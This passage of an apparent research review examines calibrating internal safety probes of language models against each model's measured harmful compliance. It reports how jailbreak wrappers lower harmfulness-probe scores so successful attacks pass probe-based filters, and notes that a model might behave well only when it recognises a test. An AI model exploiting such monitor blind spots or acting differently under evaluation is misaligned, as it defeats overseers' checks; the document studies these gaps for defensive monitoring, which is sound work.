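# Calibrating internal safety indicators against each model's own behaviour

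## Internal safety indicators and the problem of comparing them across models

An internal safety indicator is a number that researchers compute from the inner workings of a language model and use as a sign of its safety, for example of how likely the model is to help with a harmful request. Most safety tests examine only what a model writes. An internal indicator uses numbers the model has already computed before it writes an answer, so it takes little extra computation and is available before the answer exists. Developers and outside auditors would also like to track these indicators from one model to the next to find out whether models are getting safer. However, each model has its own internal scale, so a reading from one has no fixed meaning in another. Anchoring, one proposed remedy, leaves the internal scales as they are and calibrates each model's indicator against that model's measured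 behaviour.

### How a probe produces a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The model's layers process these lists in sequence, each computing an update and adding it to them. The running total after a given layer is called the residual stream, and its values for a particular input are the model's activations. An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the number of dimensions is the model's width.

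Many properties of an input show up as directions in this space. The simplest way to find a direction for harmfulness is to average the model's activations at one layer over a batch of harmful requests, do the same for a batch of harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting direction points from the harmless activations towards the harmful ones. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that separates the two classes using weights fitted to labelled examples. A linear probe's score for an activation x is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of x's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. A score of zero marks the boundary between the classes, and higher scores mean the activation is further into the positive side. The score changes only when the activation moves along w, so, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language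 Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out, an activation can shift at right angles to w without changing its score.

A model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of a response, so a safety score can be computed before the answer begins. The activation at the last prompt token reflects the full request and none of the reply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, recorded this activation at one fixed layer and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to predict whether judges would label the coming response unsafe. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the probe gave a score of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model then refused. This is an outcome probe because it was trained on what the model does. A harmfulness probe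 learns only to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Various harm-related signals are easy to find. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report up to 99% accuracy from intermediate layers before generation begins.

### How testers measure harmful compliance

Harmful compliance is a model response that a stated judge counts as fulfilling a harmful request. Measuring it requires a set of requests, a way of generating responses, and a judge, which may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a typical method in *RAS*. They gave each model the requests from HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories of prohibited use, and generated responses of up to 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. A second language model, fine-tuned for the purpose, then read each request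 with its response and labelled it 1 if the response could directly assist with the request and 0 if it could not. The average of these labels is the attack success rate, which is also the behaviour's base rate, the share of tested inputs on which it occurs. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 10.6%.

That figure depends as much on the measurement procedure as on the model. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gave the same model 20 requests from another collection, JailbreakBench, searched the first 250 characters of each response for refusal phrases, and reported a refusal rate of 57%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparing such rates when they aren't comparable. Any flaws in the behavioural labels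 carry over to an indicator anchored to them, so anchoring requires, at a minimum, the same measurement procedure for every model.

AUROC is one of two quantities that describe how well a score predicts the judge's label. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The outcome probe of Li and colleagues reached 0.983 on Llama, which means that about 98 times in 100 it scored a request that led to an unsafe response above one that did not. On Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, the figure was 0.889. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten does not change it.

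A probe is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the behaviour occurs. For example, the behaviour should occur on about 30% of the inputs to which the probe gives 30%. A probe can rank inputs very well and still be overconfident throughout. Conversely, *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a probe that always predicts the overall rate may be perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish inputs on which the behaviour occurs from those on which it doesn't.

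### Why a score of 5 in one model is not a 5 in another

If a probe on model A and a probe on model B both give a request a score of 5, we can't infer whether the two models are equally likely to comply. Each score is a sum over a model's coordinates, and the two models may have different numbers of them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 28 layers and a width of 3,584 for Qwen2.5 7B, which is about the same size. Even when two models have the same width, coordinate 17 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other if they were trained separately.

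Activations also differ in overall size. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that a raw score mixes angle with length, because the projection of an activation onto a direction equals the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between them. In their tests, dividing out the length made no difference to accuracy, which suggests that length matters little within a single model. The differences between models are large and are easiest to see in steering, where researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the output. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that Llama-8B needed multiples of 5 to 25 and Qwen-7B multiples of 100 to 250, and linked the gap to Qwen's generally larger activations. Typical lengths also change with depth, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*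 (2026) expresses steering strength as a fraction of the activation's own length, and Raj reports it relative to the average length at the layer.

The layer to probe must also be chosen for each model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes separate probes for a 32-layer Llama model and a 62-layer Gemma model, with the layer searched for separately in each. The best layer can vary even within one model. When Tsatsos used the training prompts to select it, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, depending on which prompts were in the training set. Models also differ in their tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The same sentence is split differently in different models, and each chat model wraps it in its own markers, so "the last prompt token" is not the same token in every model.

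The scale of a probe's scores also depends on the analyst's choices. A stronger penalty on large weights shrinks w and therefore the scores. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compares a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer at every token and keeps the maximum of the smoothed token scores. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the simpler probe has 3,584 weights and the larger one has 100,352. Their scores would be on different scales even on the same model.

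Logistic regression converts a score of 5 into a probability of 99.3% whatever the model, but this is the probability of the training label in data like the training data, so it does not solve these problems. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests, and chose the threshold that caught 90% of its unsafe prompts. With the same models and threshold, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench.

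Dividing by the spread of the scores does not help enough either. For 14 models, Messenger measured the distance between the harmful and the harmless cluster in units of their spread. Three models landed near 5:

| Model | Separation | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.94 | 38% |
| DarkIdol, a Llama model fine-tuned to drop refusals | 5.45 | 97% |

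These numbers are rough, since the separations come from 16 pairs of prompts and the 95% interval for the Qwen model runs from 2.79 to 6.50. Even with 20 requests per model, though, sampling error does not explain the difference between 5% and 97%.

AUROC has no units, which makes it a natural choice for comparing models fairly, and Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *Silent Alarm*. They measured how well safety-related words, read out from the layers just before the answer, separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.975 and a safety-tuned Qwen3 model 0.976, yet the first gave harmful responses to 2.2% of dangerous prompts and the second to 34.5%. Part of that gap may be grading error, because the Qwen model tends to declare a request illegal and then offer a safe alternative, which the grader can mistake for help. The ordinary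 Qwen3-8B is less affected by this problem, and with an AUROC of 0.979 it still gave harmful responses to 6.7% of dangerous prompts, three times Gemma's rate. Wu and Wei legitimately use AUROC to compare how readable a signal is when they track probe error (1 − AUROC) across 20 models in five families, but it doesn't measure how often a model misbehaves.

Mismatched units can also create a false trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered a series of Qwen3 models with a fixed raw strength at a fixed layer, and the effect seemed to grow steadily with model size. But relative to the activations, the strength ranged from 12% to 27%, with no regular dependence on model size. Correcting any one of the raw units, the measure of success, or the fixed layer and strength removed the rise. With better controls they found no significant trend, although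 the data could not exclude a moderate rise. Their experiment tested steering, but the same objection would apply to a chart of raw probe scores against model size.

### Matching models to a reference

One way to compare models is to put them on a common scale by matching their representations. The Refusal Alignment Score (RAS) of Huang and colleagues does this with a reference model, such as the official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they subtract the reference's average activation on safe requests from its average on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. They then run harmful requests through a related target model, some plain and some framed as jailbreaks to get around refusals, and compute the cosine between the target's activations and the reference's directions. Averaging the cosines over a window of layers gives one raw number per model. They use the attack success rates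 of other models in the family to rescale the drop from the reference's own number into a score from 0 to 100. Across 18 held-out variants from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the score correlated at 0.934 with the measured rate of non-compliance.

The cosine is meaningful only if each coordinate and layer of the target model plays the same role as its counterpart in the reference model. Huang and colleagues state this as a requirement, and it is reasonable for descendants of one base model. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to two descendants of each. On XSTest, the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027, even though the harmfulness direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' ranking of prompts transferred better than the scale of their scores. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts in the base models, and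 38% to 68% in the descendants made by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

The requirement fails across model families, since a vector of 3,584 numbers has no angle with one of 4,096. Huang and colleagues therefore build separate directions for each family and warn that raw cosines cannot be compared between families. On plain harmful requests, the official Gemma model had a cosine of 0.037 and an attack success rate of 23.0%, while an uncensored Qwen variant had a cosine of 0.049 and a success rate of 97.6%. Even within the Llama family, one variant had a cosine of 0.074 and a success rate of 28.1%, while another had 0.064 and 93.9%. The rescaled score is not a probability of safe behaviour either, because every reference model receives about 97.7 whatever its attack success rate. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), a study of image generators, tests whether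 a safety-related shift in one model maps onto a meaningful shift in another, without assuming a common width, basis or scale. The mapping can succeed only if the two models share structure.

### Calibrating each model against itself

Anchoring drops the requirement of shared structure. Fix a set of requests and a judge. For model m and request x, let S_m(x) be the score of the internal indicator, and let Y_m(x) be 1 if the judge counts the model's response as harmful compliance and 0 if not. Then estimate, separately for each model, the calibration map

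g_m(s) = P(Y_m = 1 | S_m = s),

which is the share of requests with score s that the model goes on to fulfil. The comparison between models runs through g_m and never through S_m.

In an invented example, a score of 5 goes with compliance on 4% of requests in model A and 60% in model B. If A reaches 60% only at a score of 11, then A's 11 corresponds to B's 5. Multiplying all of A's scores by ten would stretch its calibration map along the horizontal axis but leave each request's probability unchanged. The same holds for any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, so two models can be compared without having the same width, activation size or probe settings. These properties can still affect how good the indicator is. If the score S_m is unrelated to compliance, the calibration map g_m is flat at the base rate, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for telling requests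 apart. A calibration map should therefore be reported with a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

In psychometrics, measurement invariance means that an instrument relates to the underlying trait in the same way in two populations. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to language models, treats it as necessary for any comparison of scores between populations. Raw probe scores plainly fail this condition. Anchoring avoids the problem by expressing each score as the probability of an event. This shifts the requirement from the scores to the labels, because a recorded 1 must then stand for the same conduct in every model.

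This proposal does not seem to have a founding paper. It combines methods that are already used separately. Li and colleagues train probes on a model's own judged responses. *N-GLARE* (2025) ranks models by how far certain internal patterns separate and checks the ranking against conventional red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. RAS is the closest to the proposal because it already uses measured behaviour to set its scale. However, it uses one number per model and takes the scale from other models in the family, whereas anchoring works request by request and takes the scale from the model itself.

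Whether this is enough depends on what a change in g_m means. Suppose a developer's new model shows a lower probability of harmful compliance than its predecessor at every level of the indicator. The new model may be safer, or it may have learned to produce responses that the judge labels safe, or to behave well when it recognises a test. A calibration map fitted to the judge's labels would fall in the same way in each case. It is therefore unclear whether anchoring yields safety trends that hold from model to model or only reproduces the blind spots of the behavioural tests in an internal measurement.

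## Choosing what the signal should predict: the request or the response

Anchoring can start from the score of a harmfulness probe, which rates the request, or of an outcome probe, which rates the response the model is about to give. Both scores should be low for a harmless request. The harmfulness score should be high for any harmful request, but the outcome score should be high only if the model is going to comply with it. The request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence scored 0.069 on Li and colleagues' outcome probe and 0.998 on a harmfulness probe at the same layer. Both scores were right, since the request was harmful and Llama refused it.

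Researchers usually validate internal indicators against labels of the request, because datasets of harmful and harmless prompts already include them. Outcome labels require someone to generate and judge responses for every model. The choice of label matters because evidence suggests that safety-trained models are less likely to fulfil the requests with the highest harmfulness scores.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

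*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that each chat model it studied has one direction in activation space that controls refusal. Removing this direction at every layer and token made the models give unsafe answers to harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later work often assumed that the direction also measured harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template has added its closing markers. Both readings come after the complete request, and the markers between them are identical for every request. Zhao and colleagues formed one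 cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last prompt token, both kinds of exception were closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, so the two are nearly perpendicular.

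Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the harmfulness direction might have been just another refusal direction. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter objected that "No" is an answer here, so the refusal direction had not produced a real refusal. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by eliciting words typical of refusals.

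A probe may therefore measure different things depending on which token it reads. This is hard to check within a single model because harm and refusal usually go together. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, got around the problem by using disagreements between models. For models A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered, and computed

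Π = π_A + π_B − 1,

where π_A is the AUROC of A's score for A's own refusals and π_B is the same for B. If both scores depended only on the request, they would rank these prompts identically, any gain for A would be an equal loss for B, and Π would be 0. If each score followed its own model's decision, Π would be positive. They left two of their 15 models out of this comparison, because the refusal labels for those two were mostly wrong on the disputed prompts. Over the 78 pairs formed by the other 13, the median was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening with a refusal phrase gave 0.45. The test can't exclude a part of the refusal decision that all models share, but it confirms the difference between the two positions.

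One of their harmless prompts asked for four synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and only the score at the last instruction token flagged it, which was a false alarm. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and only the score at the last prompt token flagged it, matching the model's own mistake. At the last prompt token, layers in the first 40% of the network carried little information about whether the model would refuse, and the link to refusal strengthened from about the middle onwards.

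### Successful jailbreaks get lower harmfulness scores

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good harmfulness score also identifies the requests a model will fulfil. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals from JailbreakBench and prepared two versions of each, one plain and one inside a wrapper (surrounding text intended to get past refusals). They spread five families of wrapper evenly over the harmful and benign goals, so that the wrapper could not reveal whether a goal was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged them.

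The indicator was computed from attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention is normally measured at positions that depend on the prompt, so adding a wrapper would change both the text and where the measurement was taken. Luo and colleagues therefore inserted three trained vectors at a fixed place before the user's text and measured how much the final token attended to them. A classifier trained on a separate dataset, BeaverTails, converted these measurements into a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Its AUROC on held-out BeaverTails prompts was 0.985. The model generated its responses without the inserted vectors.

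| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals fulfilled | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against benign | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, fulfilled against not fulfilled, harmful goals only | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the harmful requests more likely to succeed and lowered their scores. The effect estimates imply that scores fell by about 0.22 on average for harmful requests and rose by 0.03 for benign ones. The score still separated harmful from benign requests fairly well. Among the wrapped harmful requests, however, a random successful attack scored higher than a random failed one only 22% of the time (95% interval 11% to 34%). The plain requests show the same reversal, so the wrappers did not create it, although only five of the plain requests succeeded.

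A likely explanation comes from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same but varying how explicit the wording was. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions, 71 of the middle ones and 340 of the most indirect. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and for 297 of those it gave at least one answer that two graders both rated harmful when judged against the original request. Karne also measured the model's harm signal at the last instruction token, in units of its spread among benign prompts. The signal averaged between 3.1 and 4.9 for refused requests across the three versions, and between 1.2 and 1.5 for answered ones.

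So the model refused the requests that registered strongly as harmful and answered many of the others. If this is general, a high harmfulness score in a safety-trained model partly predicts refusal, and we should expect some reversal. The reversal should vanish in a model that rarely refuses. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Mistral fulfilled 68% of the plain harmful requests and 70% of the wrapped ones, and the score computed from its own activations had an outcome AUROC of 0.470, close to chance. Qwen fulfilled only 10% of the wrapped requests and had an outcome AUROC of 0.078. The Qwen figure rests on ten successes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

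A harmfulness score is hard to calibrate against a model's rate of harmful compliance. The lowest-scoring requests in a mixed set would be mostly harmless and the highest-scoring mostly refused, so harmful compliance would be most frequent at scores in between. Even if the score were rescaled, the calibration map would rise and then fall, and its shape would change with the proportion of harmless requests in the test.

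Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, so a harmfulness probe could catch them. Their detector, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations at the last instruction token with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. In the larger test by Mishra and colleagues, which used 2,248 reworded requests, Llama Guard 3 instead beat Latent Guard in all 15 models. At the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, and the models' own refusals caught 32%.

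Luo and colleagues also calculated how the reversal affects a filter that blocks prompts with high harmfulness scores. They set the threshold to block 5% of benign prompts, and it actually blocked 5.7%. The filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded, so 23 of the 27 successful attacks got through. Among the prompts it admitted, the share that led to harmful responses rose from 27% to 35.4%. The filter still helped, because the number of harmful responses fell from 27 to 23, and it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have while blocking the same share of benign prompts. The reversal explains only some of the misses. About half of the successful attacks that got through would have done so even without a wrapper, and Luo and colleagues attribute 24% of the leakage to the reversed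 ranking. That share rises to 53% when the threshold is set to block 10% of benign prompts.

The finding holds under several changes of method. Four other internal signals, including one that needs no inserted vectors, gave outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, classified only 14 of the 27 successes as harmful, but the outcome AUROC was still 0.220. Luo and colleagues then tested seven stronger attack methods and pooled the results with those for the three target models, which gave an outcome AUROC of 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422). However, the pooled experiments share one set of 200 goals, and Luo and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent experiments. No human checked the outcome labels.

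### Predicting the response instead

Harmful compliance requires a harmful request and a model that answers it. A harmfulness probe measures only the first condition and a refusal probe only the second, so a refusal probe would give similar readings for a request for a cake recipe and a harmful request that the model is willing to answer. An outcome probe trained on judged responses can use information about both conditions.

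Luo and colleagues trained an outcome probe on the attention features they had already collected, changing only the labels, which now recorded whether Llama had produced a harmful response. They kept all versions of a goal together when splitting the data. On wrapped harmful requests, the AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.930, so the features already contained the information. The AUROC was 0.875 when the test used a wrapper family absent from training, and 0.725 on 350 prompts from another dataset, WildJailbreak. When the outcome probe blocked as many prompts as the harmfulness filter had, only 6.2% of the prompts it admitted led to harmful responses.

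Part of that success could come from detecting which wrapper family tends to work. By Llama Guard's labels, a baseline given each family's actual success rate scored 0.156 lower than the probe, so by those labels the probe also ranked requests within families. By Qwen3's labels, the AUROC was 0.883, but there were too few successes to tell whether the probe did more than detect the family.

Transfer to unfamiliar attacks is less certain than the 0.875 result suggests. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on success labels for nine attack methods and tested them on a tenth. The probes' accuracy was often worse than random guessing, and the mean was typically under 70%. Luo and colleagues ran an easier test, holding out one family of template-based wrappers and training on others with the same set of goals. They do not claim transfer to different kinds of attack.

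Li and colleagues at Fujitsu Research studied four model families. Each model responded to 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a response counted as unsafe if at least three of four judges labelled it so.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Outcome AUROC (95% interval) | Harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 (0.967–0.995) | 0.973 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 (0.904–0.966) | 0.898 |
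| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 (0.859–0.932) | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 (0.807–0.947) | 0.850 |

The last column is the better evidence that these probes predict responses. A detector could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly but carry no information about what Llama will do. If all 49 unsafe responses came from harmful requests, this detector would rank each of them above the 500 harmless requests and tie it with the 451 harmful requests that ended safely. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be (500 + 225.5) / 951, or about 0.76. On harmful requests alone, it would score 0.5. The AUROC of Llama's probe barely falls when the harmless requests are removed, while Mistral's drops from 0.899 to 0.810, so more of Mistral's overall figure comes from recognising harmful requests.

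The drawback of predicting the model's decision is that the signal is less independent of the model. Mishra and colleagues compared 38 detectors, and all those that clearly caught more harmful requests than the model's own refusals did were closely tied to the refusal decision. Moving Latent Guard from the last instruction token to the last prompt token raised the share of harmful requests it caught from 23% to 44%. At this position, more training on harm labels made a linear probe worse, which would not be expected of a detector of harm. With 100 examples per class, the probe caught 8 percentage points more than the refusals did, and with 2,000 it caught 2.5 points fewer. Mishra and colleagues conclude that such detectors are early copies of the model's behaviour and cannot serve as an independent check on it.

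Some of the extra detections also came from labelling errors. The study counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. When the researchers audited 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. The detectors had picked up refusals that were mislabelled as answers. Indicators calibrated to labels like these would count many refusals as compliance.

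### The Fujitsu audit

Li and colleagues drew up eleven checks, which they call gates, and applied them to an earlier set of harmfulness and refusal probes. The first eight in the table concern prediction, the ninth is a stress test and the last two concern causal claims.

| Check | Condition for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples express the intended contrast | Partial |
| Layer | Chosen layer lies in the middle or later part of the model | Pass |
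| Shortcuts | Paraphrasing lowers AUROC by less than 15 points | Pass |
| Transfer | AUROC of at least 0.75 on held-out categories of harm | Pass |
| Length | Matching lengths changes AUROC by at most 5 points | Partial |
| Natural data | AUROC of at least 0.70 on real user conversations | Partial |
| Input only | Probe beats one on the input embeddings by 10 points | Pass |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC returns to within 0.05 of 0.5 | Pass |
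| Perturbed activations | No threshold | Reported only |
| Causal agreement | Three methods correlate at 0.6 or more | Fail |
| Specificity | Removing the direction preserves other abilities | Partial |

A probe can pass the shortcut check and still rely on a shortcut. The check's paraphrases left the numbering of the test prompts unchanged, and in these earlier data the numbers correlated with the labels. Small targeted changes to the activations also reversed the probes' rankings, so good performance on ordinary inputs is not evidence of robustness.

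How good the probes seemed depended heavily on what they were compared with. In a scenario that varied whether a prompt looked like a test, the probes' AUROC was 0.40 higher than that of a search for 16 refusal patterns in the response. Li and colleagues then compared the probes with the best single safety judge for each task. The probes' AUROC was 0.018 higher for recognising harmful requests and 0.010 lower for predicting unsafe responses. They had chosen both the probe type and the judge after seeing the results, so these small differences don't establish which is better. When a coding error inverted one judge's scores, the probe on Qwen3-8B appeared to lead by 0.818, but its lead was 0.030 after the correction.

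The judges disagreed in some scenarios. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a scenario where users put pressure on the model over several turns, the mean kappa across pairs of the three judges was 0.44. Two large general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. These figures don't show which judge is right, since two judges may share an error. But with this much disagreement, the same indicator on the same model could get quite different calibration maps from different judges.

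For the causal check, the researchers used three methods to estimate how strongly a probe's direction affects the response to each prompt. The first steers along the direction, the second (attribution patching) uses gradients to approximate the effect of swapping activations between prompts, and the third learns a single direction along which such swaps change the output. The steering and learned-direction estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.80, but attribution patching correlated with them only at −0.20 to 0.05, and all four model families failed the check. The criterion may be too strict, because it was also not met in a control analysis where interventions changed refusal rates by 70.8 percentage points on Llama and 45.8 on Gemma. Anchoring requires only prediction, so the failure does not rule it out. But if a probe detects something that is only correlated with compliance, retraining the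 model could remove that correlation, and the probe would need to be recalibrated for each new version.

### Requirements for a valid anchor

The outcome labels have to come from the model under study. Luo and colleagues tested the same 100 wrapped requests on three models, and the requests succeeded 27 times on Llama, 70 times on Mistral and 10 times on Qwen. They also sampled five more responses per request from each model. Outcomes differed between models at a rate of 0.81, compared with 0.29 if the choice of model had made no difference. Changing the prompt format also changes a model's responses, and therefore its labels. Li and colleagues obtained an outcome AUROC of 0.983 on Llama with its normal chat format and 0.808 when it continued raw text.

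Training examples may not need to match the model's own behaviour as closely as test labels do. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes to predict whether Qwen3-14B's responses would be harmful. Training on the model's exact messages gave an AUROC of 97.1%, and training on templated text gave 95.9%. Text from other sources may therefore be good enough for finding a direction, but the model's own responses are still needed to test whether that direction predicts its behaviour.

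The test content must also be new to the probe. In the earlier Fujitsu data, identical requests appeared in both the training and test sets. The later study, which produced the AUROCs from 0.889 to 0.983, fixed the numbering and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split. This mattered because its 1,000 prompts per model contained only 700 distinct texts. Li and colleagues tested harmfulness probes on a separate dataset, and the probes reached 0.873 to 0.886, but those labels describe requests. Nobody has yet shown that the Fujitsu outcome probes transfer to a new source.

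Luo and colleagues showed that new kinds of text can damage a score in different ways. The AUROC of their harmfulness score fell from 0.985 on the original data to 0.858 on paraphrases, 0.850 on WildJailbreak and about 0.8 on French and Chinese translations. Decisions at the original threshold worsened more, with F1, which combines precision and recall, falling from 0.925 to 0.559 on WildJailbreak. Recalibrating the score on the original data helped on five of the new datasets, but it increased the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.041 to 0.171 on English prompts translated into another language and back. A calibration map that is accurate on one set of requests may therefore be wrong on another, even if the score still ranks requests well.

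Test results also depend on how researchers transform the prompts. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, the score seemed to hold up, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple character statistic reached 0.997 or more, because the encoding itself identified the harmful class. When they encoded both harmful and harmless prompts, the score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

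An internal indicator should also beat simpler methods that don't need the model's activations. For requests, the standard one is a classifier on weighted word counts (TF-IDF). On the reworded prompts of Mishra and colleagues, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.75 for harmfulness, against a median of 0.62 for Latent Guard. A linear probe with 2,000 training examples per class did better, at 0.809, but a classifier on general-purpose sentence embeddings almost matched it at 0.794. The probe had a clear advantage only on persuasively framed requests. Similarly, Tsatsos's probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that lead on an independent set. The margin may also be small when predicting outcomes. On WildJailbreak, the outcome probe of Luo and colleagues scored 0.725 and word counts scored 0.651, with an interval of 0.016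 to 0.139 for the difference.

Response length is also a useful baseline. In a Fujitsu scenario that gave the model different personas, length alone predicted the recorded outcome on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe. The probe beat length only on Mistral, by 2.5 percentage points. Length can't replace an early indicator because it isn't available until the model has responded. But when length predicts the label almost perfectly, a probe could do well by predicting whether the answer will be long or short, so Li and colleagues stopped counting the scenario as a clear win for the probes.

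## Turning a signal into a probability of harmful compliance

Even if an outcome score beats these baselines on one model and its values lie between 0 and 1, we can't read those values as probabilities of harmful compliance. Anchoring requires the calibration map g_m, and the methods for fitting one come from statistics and machine learning research that predates language models.

### Splitting, scoring and labelling

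The analyst needs separate sets of requests for training the probe, fitting the map and testing the map. A probe usually separates its own training requests better than new ones, so a map fitted to the training scores would be overconfident. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) calibrates probes that predict whether a model will answer a medical question correctly. It holds out 20% of the data, using half to fit the map and half for the final test.

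The map must be tested on content that was not used to fit either the map or the probe, or the results will look too good. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, show how large this effect can be. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and theirs had to name which of 20 secret words was hidden in the other model. One confidence score they tested was a number the oracle wrote itself. On Qwen3-8B, this number was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516), and it differed from the actual accuracy by 58 percentage points on average. After they fitted a standard correction (Platt scaling, explained below) to a random half of the samples, the average gap on the other half was 0.9 points. When they fitted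 the correction to ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, the gap was 21.9 points.

The correction was fitted to the oracle's overall accuracy, which differed from word to word, and the score was no more informative than before. The penalty for a content split varied between oracles, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was only 1.8 points (1.7 versus 3.5). For harmful requests, the equivalent precaution is to keep every paraphrase, translation and jailbreak of a goal in the same set.

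The analyst then freezes the probe, the layer and the token position, and records a score s_i for each calibration request. If the probe gives a probability p, calibration usually starts from its log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The model answers the same request in its normal chat format, and the judge gives the response a label y_i.

A single label per request is noisy if the model samples its responses. In the three-model comparison by Luo and colleagues, the models' labels differed on 64% of requests when each model gave one response. They estimate that random variation between samples would by itself produce disagreement on 54%. Averaging the labels of several responses gives a steadier target, and the methods below also work with the resulting fractions.

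### Fitting the calibration map

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s_i + b)).

The values of a and b are those that minimise the negative log-likelihood,

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)],

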